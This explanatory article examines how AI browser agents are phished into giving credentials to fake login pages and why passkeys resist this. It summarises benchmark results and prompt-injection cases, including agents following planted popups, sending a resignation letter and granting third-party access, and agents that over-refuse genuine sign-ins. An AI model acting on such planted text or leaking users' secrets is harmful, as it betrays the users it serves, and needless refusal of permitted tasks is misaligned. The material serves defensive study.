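# Passkeys, password managers and user takeover as defences against credential phishing of browser agents

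## What is credential phishing of a browser agent, and what would make it impossible?

Credential phishing means tricking someone into giving a credential, such as a password or a one-time code, to a website that imitates the real one. Browser agents are AI systems that read web pages and click, type and navigate for a user. An agent that can sign in for its user can, like the user, be tricked into entering a credential on a fake login page. Passkeys, password managers and having the user take over the login all offer some defence, but they differ in how much they depend on the user or agent noticing that the page is fake.

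Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent opens the inbox and finds a message with the power company's logo, an amount due and a link. The link leads to a login page that looks exactly like the company's, but its address is power-billing.example instead of power.example. The agent has the user's password and must decide whether to sign in. If it signs in, the attacker gets the password. If it refuses and stops there, the user's real electricity bill remains unpaid.

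*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) builds test scenarios from cases like this one. It argues that a user who delegates such a task also delegates the security decision of whether the site asking for the secret is entitled to it. All seven models tested leaked account information in some runs. Those tests used fictional services, but in *Scamlexity* the security company Guardio used a real phishing page, a copy of the Wells Fargo login that criminals had already put online. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, marked an email containing the link as a to-do item from the bank, opened the page and helped the user fill in the form. The user had no occasion to check the sender's address or the link.

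### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser agent works in a loop. The software around the model captures the current page and passes it to the model along with the user's task. The model returns an action, the software carries it out in the browser, and the loop starts again with whatever page results. The capture may be text, an image or both. The text usually comes from the page's HTML, which the software trims to a tree of page elements (the document object model, or DOM) or to the accessibility tree that browsers build for screen readers. The image is a screenshot, often with marks on the items the agent can click. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write one step of the loop as

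aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

Here sₜ is what the agent observes at step t, T is the task, B is background information from the user (possibly including passwords), and Hₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions. Π is the agent and its model, which turn these inputs into the next action aₜ. An action consists of an operation, such as click or type, and a target, such as a form field. Some actions also include an argument, such as the text to type.

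Whoever writes the page writes part of sₜ, and so can influence what the agent does next. In the formula, signing in is an action like any other. As Guo and colleagues observe, the agent has to work out from the page whether the task requires a login, and the page may belong to the attacker.

An agent's access depends on where its browser runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run as extensions inside the user's everyday browser, with access to its tabs and signed-in accounts. Other agents launch a clean browser on the same computer, which has no saved sign-ins, although the agent can still read local files. A cloud browser runs on the provider's computers and starts without the user's saved sign-ins or local files. Some providers let the user sign in during a session and keep that sign-in for later ones.

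### What a fake page cannot copy

A forged login page can copy every word and pixel of the real one, but not its address, which browsers use to keep sites apart. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port, so https://www.power.example and https://login.power.example are different origins because their hosts differ. Changing https to http, or the port from 443 to 80, also produces a different origin.

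The registrable domain is coarser. It is the part of the host name that one owner registers, so both of those addresses share power.example. No formula can find it for every address, because some suffixes have one part (.com) and others have two or more (.com.au), so browsers use a maintained list, the Public Suffix List. It also covers hosting services that give each customer their own name. For example, according to web.dev, example.github.io is a registrable domain, although github.io looks like an ordinary site.

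Attackers put a familiar name at the start of an address because people read from the left, but the end of the hostname shows who owns it. For example, power.example.bill-help.example belongs to whoever registered bill-help.example. Ahmed and colleagues include this trick in their scenarios, along with one-letter misspellings, wrong suffixes and lookalike characters.

The browser shows the origin in the address bar and leaves the user to check it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of agents and web security, notes that this presumes a user who sees each page, which is no longer the case when an agent drives the browser. Another old protection, the same-origin policy, stops a script on one origin from reading pages on another. But an agent reads a page on one origin and then acts on another, and Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that this makes the agent itself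 a channel between sites that the browser otherwise separates.

### Deception and prompt injection

The electricity case was an example of deception. Nothing in it was aimed at a machine; the page looked real, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion, as a person might have. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker places text in a page, message or file, and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own testing. A planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

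In practice the two overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. The popups in *LoginTrap* mix the two. They present a login as a step the agent must complete before continuing, and never ask outright for a password.

The distinction still matters when choosing a defence. A filter that searches for planted commands may find none on a lookalike login page, because its text can be identical to the real page's. OpenAI considers filtering insufficient even against injection, since detecting a well-made attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Checking the destination avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the page is.

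### Secrets, keys and cookies

A user sends the same password at every sign-in, so anyone who receives it once can use it from any computer until the user changes it. A one-time code expires quickly, but a fake site can pass it to the real site while it is still valid. This is called a relay attack, and it gives the attacker a signed-in session.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys made for one site, which stores only the public key. At sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the authenticator, the device or software that holds the private key, returns a signature on it. There is no password to hand over, and a captured signature won't work for the next challenge. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* explains that signatures alone would not end phishing, because an attacker might still trick a user into signing a challenge for the wrong website. To prevent this,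 WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, also requires the browser to report which site is asking.

After sign-in, a site usually relies on a session cookie rather than the credential. As MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* describes, the site checks the credential and replies with a cookie containing a session ID. The browser attaches this cookie to later requests, and the site treats those requests as the user's for as long as the ID is valid. A thief who copies the session ID can appear to be signed in as the user. Sites can hide the cookie from scripts on the page, but a hijacked agent doesn't need to read it, because the browser attaches it to the requests that the agent's clicks send to the site.

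### Three things an attacker may want

The reusable secret stays useful to an attacker the longest, because it works later and elsewhere. It may also open other accounts where the user has chosen the same password. A signed-in session gives access to one account until the site ends the session. The attacker may only want to take an action inside the account, such as making a payment or changing settings, which doesn't require stealing anything.

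Hossen demonstrated such an action in a test environment. The user asked the agent to summarise a page, and a two-sentence note on the page said that an access review had to be cleared first. The agent followed the link and pressed "Approve access", which granted a third party access to the user's account. The unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 undefended runs of this scenario and a similar one. The agent gave away no password, code or cookie, but the third party's access would outlast the agent's session.

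A defence can therefore completely stop one of these aims and do nothing about another. If the agent signs in to the real power.example with a passkey, no secret can leak to a fake site, but a planted message inside the account could still lead the agent to change the payment details. Hiding the password from the model has the same limit.

### A test for "impossible"

Behavioural protections depend on a model or a person judging correctly. For example, the model recognises the forgery, a classifier flags it, or the user reads the address. Better models or more careful users can make these protections fail less often. A structural protection holds even if the attacker chooses every action the agent takes.

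To test whether a defence makes phishing impossible or only less likely, suppose the attacker controls the agent's mouse and keyboard, and so can choose any Π. The defence passes if the secret still can't reach the wrong site. It fails if the password is in the task description, because the attacker can open power-billing.example and type it in. Telling the agent to check addresses first may make phishing less likely in ordinary use, but it doesn't stop this attacker. Now suppose that the agent never sees the password and that separate software fills it in only at power.example. The attacker then can't get the password into the fake form, provided the software has no "fill anyway" button that the agent can reach. The filled password must also stay out of the agent's later observations, because the agent can type a password that appears in even one screenshot into any site.

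Real attackers have less power than this. Hossen's attacker could write text on one page but could not touch the user's task, the model or the browser. The test assumes a more powerful attacker because nobody can list in advance which texts will make a model take which actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a paper on agent defences, classes the usual methods for reducing or detecting injection as heuristics that cannot give deterministic guarantees. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A protection that passes the test does not depend on solving it.

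The *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published by the US standards institute NIST in July 2025, define phishing resistance as preventing disclosure to an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the claimant being whoever is signing in. The guidelines do not count any method in which the user enters a code by hand as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can relay the code to the real site. When an agent signs in, the vigilance is partly the model's, and the definition rules out relying on that too.

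Researchers have begun to set similar standards for agents. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a passkey-like design, not yet fully built, for coding agents. It aims to stop an attacker who controls the text an agent reads from making the agent authenticate to an origin for which it has no credential. Ganesan concedes that the attacker could still misuse services the agent is allowed to use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a more general criterion that covers every behaviour of a worst-case language model. An agent passes if it leaks only what a reference agent that never obeys untrusted content would also leak. This criterion suits injection well but seems less suited to deception, since the reference agent can also mistake a forged page for the real one.

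Products often combine both kinds of protection, and their makers' labels do not always match this test. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto it. The paper counts these alignment checks among Chrome's "structural defenses". Isolating the second model from web pages makes it harder to manipulate, but the protection still depends on that model's decisions being correct, so it counts as behavioural here.

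### What any such claim assumes

Even a structural protection depends on some assumptions. The browser must correctly identify the site it is showing. Trail of Bits describes how a compromised browser could show the user one site's name while asking a security key to sign for another. The device and the authenticator must also be trustworthy, because malware or a counterfeit security key could copy the private keys. The real site must still be under its owner's control, because if an attacker takes over power.example or one of its subdomains, a check on the address may approve the attacker's page.

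Agents make these premises somewhat harder to rely on. With a cloud browser, the device that must be uncompromised belongs to the agent's provider. An attacker who controls the agent's clicks might also compromise the browser by installing a malicious extension or running a program, if the agent has permission. The test is only meaningful when the agent can operate the browser but not alter it.

### Who checks the destination

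With a passkey, the browser and the authenticator check the destination, and the authenticator signs only for the site the passkey was made for. A password manager fills in a password only if the page's address matches the one saved with the login. With user takeover, the agent pauses and the user types the secret, so the user must check the destination and may be looking at a page the agent picked.

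## How often do agents give passwords to fake sites when the model does the checking?

The simplest way to let an agent sign in uses none of these defences. The user puts the password in the task, or in a store the model can read, and the model decides which pages to give it to. Researchers tested this arrangement repeatedly during 2026, and in every study agents fell for fake sites at least some of the time. The rates vary too widely to summarise in one figure. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave account data to fake sites in 83% of runs under one set of conditions and fell for credential phishing in 6% under another. The rate depends largely on what the user asked for, what signs showed that the page was fake, and whether the model had a trustworthy address to compare it with.

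### Fake login pages with genuine twins

CredLeakBench, the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, covers 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and health providers. Every phishing case has a matching genuine case with the same service, style of request and safety instructions, so that only the destination differs. Without the genuine cases, an agent that refused every login would get a perfect score.

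Each fake has one of eight flaws. Six concern the site's name or identity: the misspellings, wrong suffixes, lookalike characters and misleading subdomains described earlier, plus bare numerical IP addresses and pages that carry one service's branding on another's host. The other two concern the connection: the correct host over unencrypted HTTP, or a certificate warning before the login form. The agent receives the displayed address along with the page's text and form fields, so the clue is always in its input. To score the agent, the researchers log what reaches each server and match it against the invented secrets, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did.

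In the directed setting, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to sign in. In the autonomous setting, the user asks the agent to sort an inbox and may not mention signing in. The table gives the percentage of phishing runs with a leak and the percentage of genuine cases in which the agent submitted no form (the paper's term is "false refusal").

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Inbox: leaks | Inbox: false refusals |
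|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

The directed averages somewhat understate how often the models leak passwords, because in half of those runs the agent had help checking the address. Without safety instructions, directed leak rates ranged from 31.2% for Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some fake sites followed the login with a "verification" page, where agents that had already given up the password tended to enter identity and financial details too.

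The last two models in the table are small, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. But newer models aren't reliably safer. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked more often than the older GPT-5-mini in both settings.

### Fewer leaks, more unfinished tasks

Every model leaked passwords less often when sorting an inbox than when asked to sign in, but also left far more genuine requests undone. Opus 4.8 was the most extreme case, leaking in only 1.8% of phishing runs but submitting nothing in 88.3% of genuine ones.

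The term "false refusal" is harsh for some of these cases, because the benchmark applies it to every genuine case in which the agent doesn't submit a form. An agent that reports a bill and asks whether to pay it therefore scores the same as one that ignores the bill. A user who only wanted the inbox sorted may well prefer the report.

The same trade-off appears when the user sounds cautious. With neutral wording in the directed setting, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 59.9% of phishing runs and completed every genuine sign-in. When the user asked it to check the address first, it leaked them in only 9.4% of phishing runs but failed 46.9% of the genuine sign-ins.

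In half of the runs, the agent did not know the service's official domain. Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's false refusals came from cautious requests in those runs, based on reading the paper's breakdowns by wording and by safety instructions together. The user had told the agent to verify an address, but nobody had given it anything to check the address against, so refusing was arguably right. This is a simpler explanation for the false refusals than a model trading usefulness for safety.

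An agent that refuses a fake link to pay an electricity bill still hasn't paid the bill, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested what they call recovery. The inbox contains a phishing message about something the user does need to deal with, and the genuine address is available elsewhere, either as a full sign-in link in the vault or as a domain in an older email. To succeed, the agent must give the genuine site the right password and leak nothing to the fake one.

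Recovery rates over 672 such cases ranged from 0% to 27.7%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it leaked in another 10.4% of cases and did neither in the remaining 61.9%. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the vault held the full link, but in only 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email and build the link itself. Opus 4.8 never leaked or recovered. In most cases it flagged the message and stopped, which is safe but leaves the user to do the task.

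### Giving the model the official address

Giving agents the official domain and telling them to "compare the page's domain against the organisation's known official domain" before entering credentials reduced both directed leaks and false refusals in five of the seven models. This would be expected if missing information causes many of the errors. GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false refusal rate fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. General advice to act safely, without the domain, helped much less. GPT-5-mini still leaked in 70.3% of runs, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often than with no advice.

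A tool that compared the address for the model lowered GPT-5-mini's leak rate slightly further, to 18.8%. However, the model could still submit the password after a mismatch or never call the tool. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leaked the password in 62.5% of runs with the tool available.

Much of the remaining leakage came from plain HTTP. In the directed setting, every model leaked passwords in 81% to 94% of cases where the host name was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Plain HTTP was the worst flaw for six of the seven models. Sonnet 5 leaked in 87.5% of these cases but in none of those with a lookalike character or a certificate warning.

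This is probably because the models, when they check at all, compare host names and ignore the rest of the address. The http page is a different origin, and anyone who controls the network between the agent and the site can read the password or substitute another page. But the instruction asked the agent to compare domains, and the domains matched, so an agent that followed it exactly would sign in.

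The leak rates fit this explanation. Plain HTTP accounts for one phishing case in eight, so an agent that missed only this flaw would leak in 12.5% of runs. With the domain supplied, Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 12.0%. Some readers may not count plain HTTP as phishing, since no impostor has registered a domain. Leaving it out would roughly halve Sonnet 5's overall directed rate, to about 10%, but most other models would still leak often.

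### Making a login look necessary

CredLeakBench's fake pages look ordinary and rely on the agent making a mistake. An attacker can also pressure the agent to log in. In LoginTrap, Guo and colleagues cloned 80 real web pages and added a popup to each that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The popup linked to a form the attacker controlled. The 1,175 tasks were everyday ones, such as finding or comparing information on the page, and the attacker did not know which task the user had set. The agents' background information included invented personal data.

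Across four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2), agents followed the login link in an average of 93% of runs and entered the data in 86%. With GPT-4o running in different agent software, the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. Defences in the task instructions, in the agent's system prompt and in a layer that supervises actions reduced leaks but did not eliminate them.

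The four models were already dated when the paper appeared in August 2026; GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024. The attack was also stronger than CredLeakBench's, because an automated process tested and reworded each popup before the trial. So 86% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would fall for an average phishing page. Once they had followed the login link, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were more likely than the other two models to fill in the form, and this finding may stay relevant for longer. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that are better at completing tasks will also be better at completing the tasks an attacker sets.

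*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the software that connects a model to a browser. The study paired each attack with a harmless version of the same interaction, so that an agent that simply could not complete a form would not be counted as resisting the attack. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, the Agent-E framework resisted 84% of attacks, while the more capable Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 43%. The commercial systems Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use did better than the open-source average, but deceptive page design still succeeded against them in 22% and 26% of cases, respectively. Those attacks included unsafe downloads and permission requests as well as requests for data.

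Some agents filled in an out-of-place form field even after the researchers removed the deceptive text. One entered a credit card number while selecting a course, apparently because the form had a space for it.

In the earlier AgentBait study, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues tried to block such steps with a second model. They first ran 500 tasks on five open-source frameworks, all using GPT-4o, with pages that invoked authority, urgency or a reward. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. Requests for sensitive data such as card and identity numbers succeeded least often, at 56.4%. Most failed attacks ended in an explicit refusal, so the model's training gave some protection.

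Their defence, Supervisor, examines each proposed action before the browser carries it out. It checks whether the page contradicts information the agent already has and whether the action goes beyond the user's task. Supervisor cut successful attacks by 78%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Safety instructions in the agent's own prompt had the weakest effect of the defences tested. Supervisor still relies on a language model to interpret the page, and in a further test with seven different models, roughly 17% of attacks got through whichever one it used.

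### Does a suspicious agent stop?

AgentBait counted refusals but did not record how often an agent expressed doubt and then submitted the data anyway. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this question. Its benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 scam sites. Four models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) visited them in about 7,500 sessions, using a profile that included a social security number, a payment card and a password.

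With no privacy guidance, the agents submitted this kind of critical data in 72.7% of sessions. The best of three prompts told the agent to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe, which reduced the rate to 49.4%. The reduction was more than 30 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but about five for Llama 4 Scout.

Even with that prompt, agents still submitted critical data in 35.9% of the sessions where they called the site suspicious. The rate was about 30 percentage points higher in sessions where the agent raised no concern. In some transcripts, an agent lists its doubts and then finds a reason to go ahead, for example that the page looks like a real bank's.

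In other cases the warning came too late. The title of the paper quotes Llama 4 Scout, which said it was suspicious after it had submitted the social security number and card details. The password manager company 1Password saw the same thing in its own benchmark. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 opening a link to a supposed shared document, fetching the user's password from a simulated vault and submitting it, and only then pointing out that the address was a lookalike. Opus 4.6 had the best safety score of the eight models tested, 92%.

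A 1,200-word guide fixed this failure. It included an instruction to read domains from the right before opening a link. Across all models and runs, critical failures such as leaked passwords fell from 287 to 10. The benchmark has only 30 scenarios and 1Password has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result agrees with CredLeakBench's finding that models can use a clear rule about addresses much better than a general warning. Meller still writes that more work is needed before the company would consider it safe to use agents to sign in.

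The most recent results are more encouraging. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested six newer models on them: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Depending on the model, scams of all kinds succeeded in 11% to 35% of runs, but credential phishing succeeded in 4% to 10%. When the user's instruction contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

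Agents that voiced suspicion were also more likely to stop here, at least when secrets were involved. After raising a concern, they went ahead in 3 of 360 runs where they were asked for credentials, card details or wallet access, but in 328 of 1,433 runs where they were asked for a payment, often reasoning that the user had requested the purchase. This suggests that training has made recent models warier of giving away secrets than money.

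These results do not show that newer models have solved the problem. The 6% in ScamWorld and the 83% in CredLeakBench both come from GPT-5.6 Luna. ScamWorld ensured that every site showed a visible sign of fraud before the agent's final action. The agents relied on such signs. Only 3.2% of their correct warnings cited the address alone, and hiding the address made little difference. In CredLeakBench, the address is usually the only thing wrong with the page, and the user has explicitly asked the agent to sign in there. An attacker who carefully copies a real login page presents the agent with the same problem as CredLeakBench.

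### What the rates mean when the model cannot see the secret

In both CredLeakBench and LoginTrap, the model has the secret and can type it into any page without needing approval from any other part of the system. This limits what readers can conclude from the figures from either one.

Moving the password to a separate component does not remove the risk if that component is also a language model. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) built a team of agents in which one, the Credential Manager, could decrypt the logins saved in the user's browser. In their attack scenario, a shopping agent reaches a fake Amazon login page on another domain and asks the Credential Manager to sign in. The Credential Manager lacks a password manager's check on the page's address, so it trusts the shopping agent and submits the real login.

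None of these set-ups would prevent a leak if an attacker chose every action the agent took. Their defences only make a leak less likely. That includes the strictest instruction in CredLeakBench, which says that vault data may go only to the official domain. Ahmed and colleagues call it "a behavioral instruction, not a technically enforced restriction". Even with a low leak rate, an attacker can send many phishing messages. If each attempt were independent, 50 messages at the 1.8% rate that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 achieved in the inbox test would produce at least one leak with probability 1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰, or about 60%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a message once will often resist it again. Still, LoginTrap found a successful attack on all 80 of its pages within nine attempts, for each of the four models.

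These rates do not apply to systems that withhold the credentials from the model. User takeover and agentic autofill both do this. In agentic autofill, a password manager fills in the login at the agent's request without showing it to the model. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often credential phishing succeeds against agents that use either defence.

The existing figures can only indicate how often such a defence would be needed. For autofill, CredLeakBench's leak rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent would request a login on the wrong page. Whether the attacker then gets the password depends on the password manager's matching rule, and a rule that checked only host names would also accept the plain-HTTP page. For user takeover, LoginTrap's 93% is more relevant because it measures how often the agents went to the attacker's login form,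 where the user would be asked to type the password. None of the experiments put a user in that position or examined what a hijacked agent could do after a genuine sign-in.

Withholding the password would not by itself get the electricity bill paid either. In nearly all of its false refusals, GPT-5-mini lacked the right address. A password manager normally stores that address with each login, so it can supply the address if the agent is able to ask for it.

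## How does a passkey refuse to work on the wrong site?

In CredLeakBench, the models had to compare addresses themselves, and they often did it badly or not at all. With a passkey, the browser makes the comparison before it asks anyone to approve the sign-in. The private key never appears in anything the agent reads, so the agent has no secret to type into a fake form.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets out the rules in *Web Authentication* (2026), the current text of the WebAuthn standard. This version, Level 3, replaced one from 2021. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026), it formally adopts passkey behaviour that browsers have shipped since 2024.

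### Creating a passkey

Suppose a customer of https://bank.example sets up a passkey. The bank's server generates a random challenge, and the bank's page passes it to the browser with an identifier for the customer's account. The page can also specify a relying party ID (RP ID), the domain name that the passkey will belong to. If it doesn't, the browser uses the page's host name.

The browser then checks that the RP ID is the page's host name or a parent domain of it, and that it isn't a public suffix such as com. In an example from W3C, a page at https://login.example.com:1337 may use login.example.com or example.com, but not m.login.example.com. An RP ID contains no scheme, so it can't distinguish https from http. Browsers therefore offer WebAuthn only to pages they loaded over a secure connection without errors. The exception is localhost, which developers use to test pages on their own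 computers.

If the RP ID fits, the browser writes a short record called the client data, which contains the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin. It then sends the authenticator the RP ID and a hash of this record, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes. Once the customer consents, the authenticator generates a new key pair and stores the private key with the RP ID. The bank receives the public key and a credential ID, a label it can later use to request this key. After checking the response, the bank saves both in the customer's account.

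### Signing in

Sign-in follows a similar path, but now the authenticator has to find an existing key:

1. The bank's server generates a new challenge and remembers it. The page passes the challenge to the browser with the RP ID bank.example, and sometimes with a list of credential IDs that the bank will accept.
2. The browser checks the RP ID against the origin of the page. It takes the origin from its own record of what it loaded, so the page can't supply a false one. If the RP ID doesn't fit, the browser normally stops here with a security error.
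3. The browser writes the client data and hashes it.
4. The browser sends the RP ID and the hash to the authenticator. The authenticator discards every key whose stored RP ID is not exactly the same. If no key remains, it returns an error.
5. The authenticator asks the user to approve, for example with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. (Whether an agent can get past this step is a question for the next section.)
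6. The authenticator signs, and the browser hands the result to the page, which sends it to the server.

Steps 2 and 4 are easy to confuse. Trail of Bits says the authenticator refuses a request from fake-bank.com for a passkey made at bank.com. That is right as a summary, but the authenticator receives only an RP ID and a hash, so it has no way to check the page's address or confirm that the browser did. The browser checks that the page is allowed to use the RP ID, and the authenticator then looks for a key made for that RP ID.

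### What the authenticator signs

The authenticator signs two pieces of data joined end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, authData ‖ SHA-256(clientData))

authData = SHA-256(RP ID) ‖ flags ‖ counter

Here ‖ means concatenation and SHA-256 is the hash function. The flags record, among other things, whether the user was present and whether the authenticator verified who the user was. The counter goes up with each signature on authenticators that support it. The RP ID hash takes 32 bytes, the flags 1, the counter 4 and the client data hash 32, so the authenticator signs 69 bytes unless it adds optional extension data.

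For a genuine sign-in, the client data looks like this, with the challenge shortened:

`{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"p5aV…","origin":"https://bank.example","crossOrigin":false}`

The signed message therefore identifies the site twice, once through the RP ID and once through the full origin. A script on the page can read the client data before it reaches the server and could try to edit it, but any edit would change the hash, and the signature would no longer match. The server can trust the origin only as far as it trusts the browser that wrote it.

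### What the server checks

The server receives the client data, the authenticator data and the signature. W3C requires it to go through a list of checks before it signs the user in. The main ones are:

| The server checks that | This stops |
|---|---|
| The credential ID belongs to the account | Someone using their own passkey to enter another person's account |
| The type is "webauthn.get" | A response from passkey creation passing as a sign-in |
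| The challenge is the one it issued | Reuse of an old response |
| The origin is one it expects | A response made on another site's page |
| Any outer page around an embedded login is one it expects | A hostile page wrapping the real login in a frame |
| The RP ID hash is the hash of bank.example | A response made for another site's RP ID |
| The flags show that the user was present and, if the bank requires it, verified | A response made without the user's approval |
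| The signature is valid under the stored public key | A response from another key, or any change to the signed data |

The server also checks that the flags describing the passkey's backup status are consistent, and it compares the counter with the last value it stored. A counter that has not gone up may mean someone copied the key, but it can also result from a malfunction or from responses arriving out of order. W3C lets each site decide how to respond.

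### A lookalike page asks for a signature

Suppose an attacker registers bank-login.example, gets a valid certificate for it and copies the bank's login page. The user has a passkey for bank.example, and a message has led the agent to the fake page.

The fake page can request a signature for its own RP ID, bank-login.example. The browser allows this because the RP ID matches the page's domain. The authenticator then looks for a key with that RP ID and finds none. The page receives the same error as when a user presses "cancel", so the error doesn't reveal whether the user has passkeys for other sites.

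If the page at bank-login.example requests a signature for bank.example instead, the browser refuses, because bank.example is neither the page's host nor a parent domain of it. The browser also refuses such a request from bank.example.login-help.example, because that host's parent domain is login-help.example.

An attacker might try to request the bank's key by its credential ID. Some sites ask for a username and then send the browser that account's credential IDs, so anyone who knows the username can collect them. The fake page can include the bank's credential ID in a request for the fake site's RP ID. In step 4 the authenticator may well find the key with that ID, but it discards the key because its stored RP ID is bank.example.

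The page could also persuade the agent to create a new passkey, and the fake site could then get valid signatures from it. But that passkey is tied to bank-login.example, and the bank has no record of its public key, so the signatures can't be used to log in to the bank.

Finally, the fake page could embed the bank's real login page in a frame. Browsers disable WebAuthn in frames from another origin by default, but the fake page can enable it. The signature would then go to the bank's own script inside the frame, and the same-origin policy would prevent the fake page from reading it. The client data would also include the fake page's origin, so the bank could reject the sign-in. The remaining danger is clickjacking, in which the fake page covers parts of the frame to trick the user into pressing the wrong button. That could cause an unwanted action at the bank, but it doesn't give the attacker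 a credential.

### Relaying a password and relaying a passkey

A relay attack makes the difference between the two kinds of credential clearest. First, suppose the account uses a password and a one-time code:

1. The agent enters the username and password at bank-login.example.
2. The attacker's server submits them to bank.example, which asks for a code.
3. The fake page asks for the code too. The agent finds it in the user's inbox, or the user reads it from a phone, and one of them enters it.
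4. The attacker's server submits the code before it expires.
5. The bank accepts the sign-in and sends a session cookie to the attacker's server.

The bank received the correct password and code, but neither shows which page the agent typed it into. React SaaS Course's *Passkeys and WebAuthn* notes that the code "is a string", so it still works after passing through the attacker's site.

Now suppose the account uses a passkey. The attacker's server starts a sign-in at bank.example, receives a genuine challenge, as anyone starting a sign-in would, and forwards it to the fake page. The fake page then asks the browser to sign the challenge for bank.example. The attack fails at step 2 of the sign-in, when the browser checks the RP ID. The authenticator never receives the request, so the attacker has nothing to send back to the bank. If the fake page uses its own RP ID instead, the attack fails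 at step 4 because the authenticator has no matching key.

If a bug made the browser skip its check, the authenticator would sign, but the bank's server should still reject the login because the client data would contain https://bank-login.example as the origin. The attacker couldn't change the origin without invalidating the signature.

The attacker can still use the fake page to request a password instead, which works if the account also accepts one.

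### A fully deceived agent

The structural test assumes that the attacker chooses every action the agent takes. To sign in at the bank, the attacker needs a fresh challenge signed with the private key for bank.example. Only the authenticator can produce that signature, and it uses the key only when the browser sends the RP ID bank.example. Unless the bank has approved other sites, the browser sends that RP ID only for pages on bank.example and its subdomains.

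The agent decides which page to open and what to click, but the browser assigns the page's origin. No sequence of clicks and keystrokes on bank-login.example can therefore produce a signature that the bank would accept. In the notation of the first section, this holds for every possible Π. It also holds if the user is fooled and wants to go ahead, because the browser refuses the bank's RP ID before any approval prompt and offers no override. Passkeys pass the test and also fit NIST's definition of phishing resistance.

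All eight of CredLeakBench's flaws would stop a passkey sign-in. Five put the page on a domain that doesn't match the bank's RP ID. Browsers refuse WebAuthn on a bare IP address because it isn't a domain name. They also don't offer it after a certificate error or over plain HTTP, which was the flaw most models missed most often. The benchmark did not test passkeys, so these conclusions come from the WebAuthn standard.

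The argument covers only signatures obtained from a fake page, not what a hijacked agent could do after a genuine sign-in at bank.example.

Some agents can run scripts inside the pages they visit, as well as click and type. An attacker who got such an agent to run a script on the bank's real page would have code running on the right origin, and the browser's check would no longer help. Running the script on a fake page would gain the attacker nothing, because the script would have the fake page's origin.

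### What the guarantee rests on

Vendors have made strong claims for and against passkeys. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, writes that passkeys make credential theft "physically impossible at the cryptographic layer". SquareX's *Passkeys Pwned* calls stealing passkeys "as trivial as traditional credential stealing".

The relay example shows why the first claim is too strong. The browser stopped the attack by comparing two names, which takes ordinary code and no cryptography. The signature protects the browser's report of the origin from being altered on its way to the server, but it doesn't ensure that the report is accurate. The guarantee also depends on an uncompromised browser, trustworthy code on the bank's own pages, the bank keeping control of its domains, and a server that performs its checks. The second claim comes from an attack on the first two.

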